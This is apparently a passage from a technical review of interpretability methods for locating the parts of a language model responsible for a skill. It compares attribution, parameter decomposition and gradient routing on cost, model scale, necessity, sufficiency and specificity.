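The benchmark tests only whether a circuit is sufficient, and the test is mild because everything outside the circuit still processes a similar prompt. To test necessity, Arora and colleagues reversed their objective, patching the top-ranked components and rewarding the contrasting answer. The new rankings were better at changing the model's answer and worse at preserving it. Redundant parts would produce this difference. In $\min(1, a+b)$ with $a = b = 1$, either term is enough to keep the output at 1, but both must be removed to lower it. A single ranking is therefore unlikely to be the best for both tests.

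| | Integrated and Expected Gradients | Matryoshka attribution | Parameter decomposition | Gradient routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Hundreds to thousands of backward passes per task | 500 to 5,000 backward passes per task, plus tuning | Training a decomposition of the whole model | Training the model with labelled data |
| Largest model | 8 billion parameters | 8 billion | 67 million | 7 billion, in LACUNA |
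| Necessity | Moderate when removing memorised text | Better with the reversed objective | Tested on each input, not for a whole skill | Likely, if no unlabelled data teaches the skill elsewhere |
| Sufficiency | Strong for circuits | Strong for circuits | A goal of training, on each input | Not expected, since the rest of the model still does much of the work |
| Specificity | Poor in the test on weights | Good in the test on weights | One edit, as a proof of concept | At risk if other parts come to rely on the region |

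The entries for specificity are the least certain. The test on weights covered one trained behaviour, with a second version of the model available for comparison. None of these studies checked whether removing the parameters chosen for a skill learned in pretraining, such as addition, would leave the model's other abilities intact.
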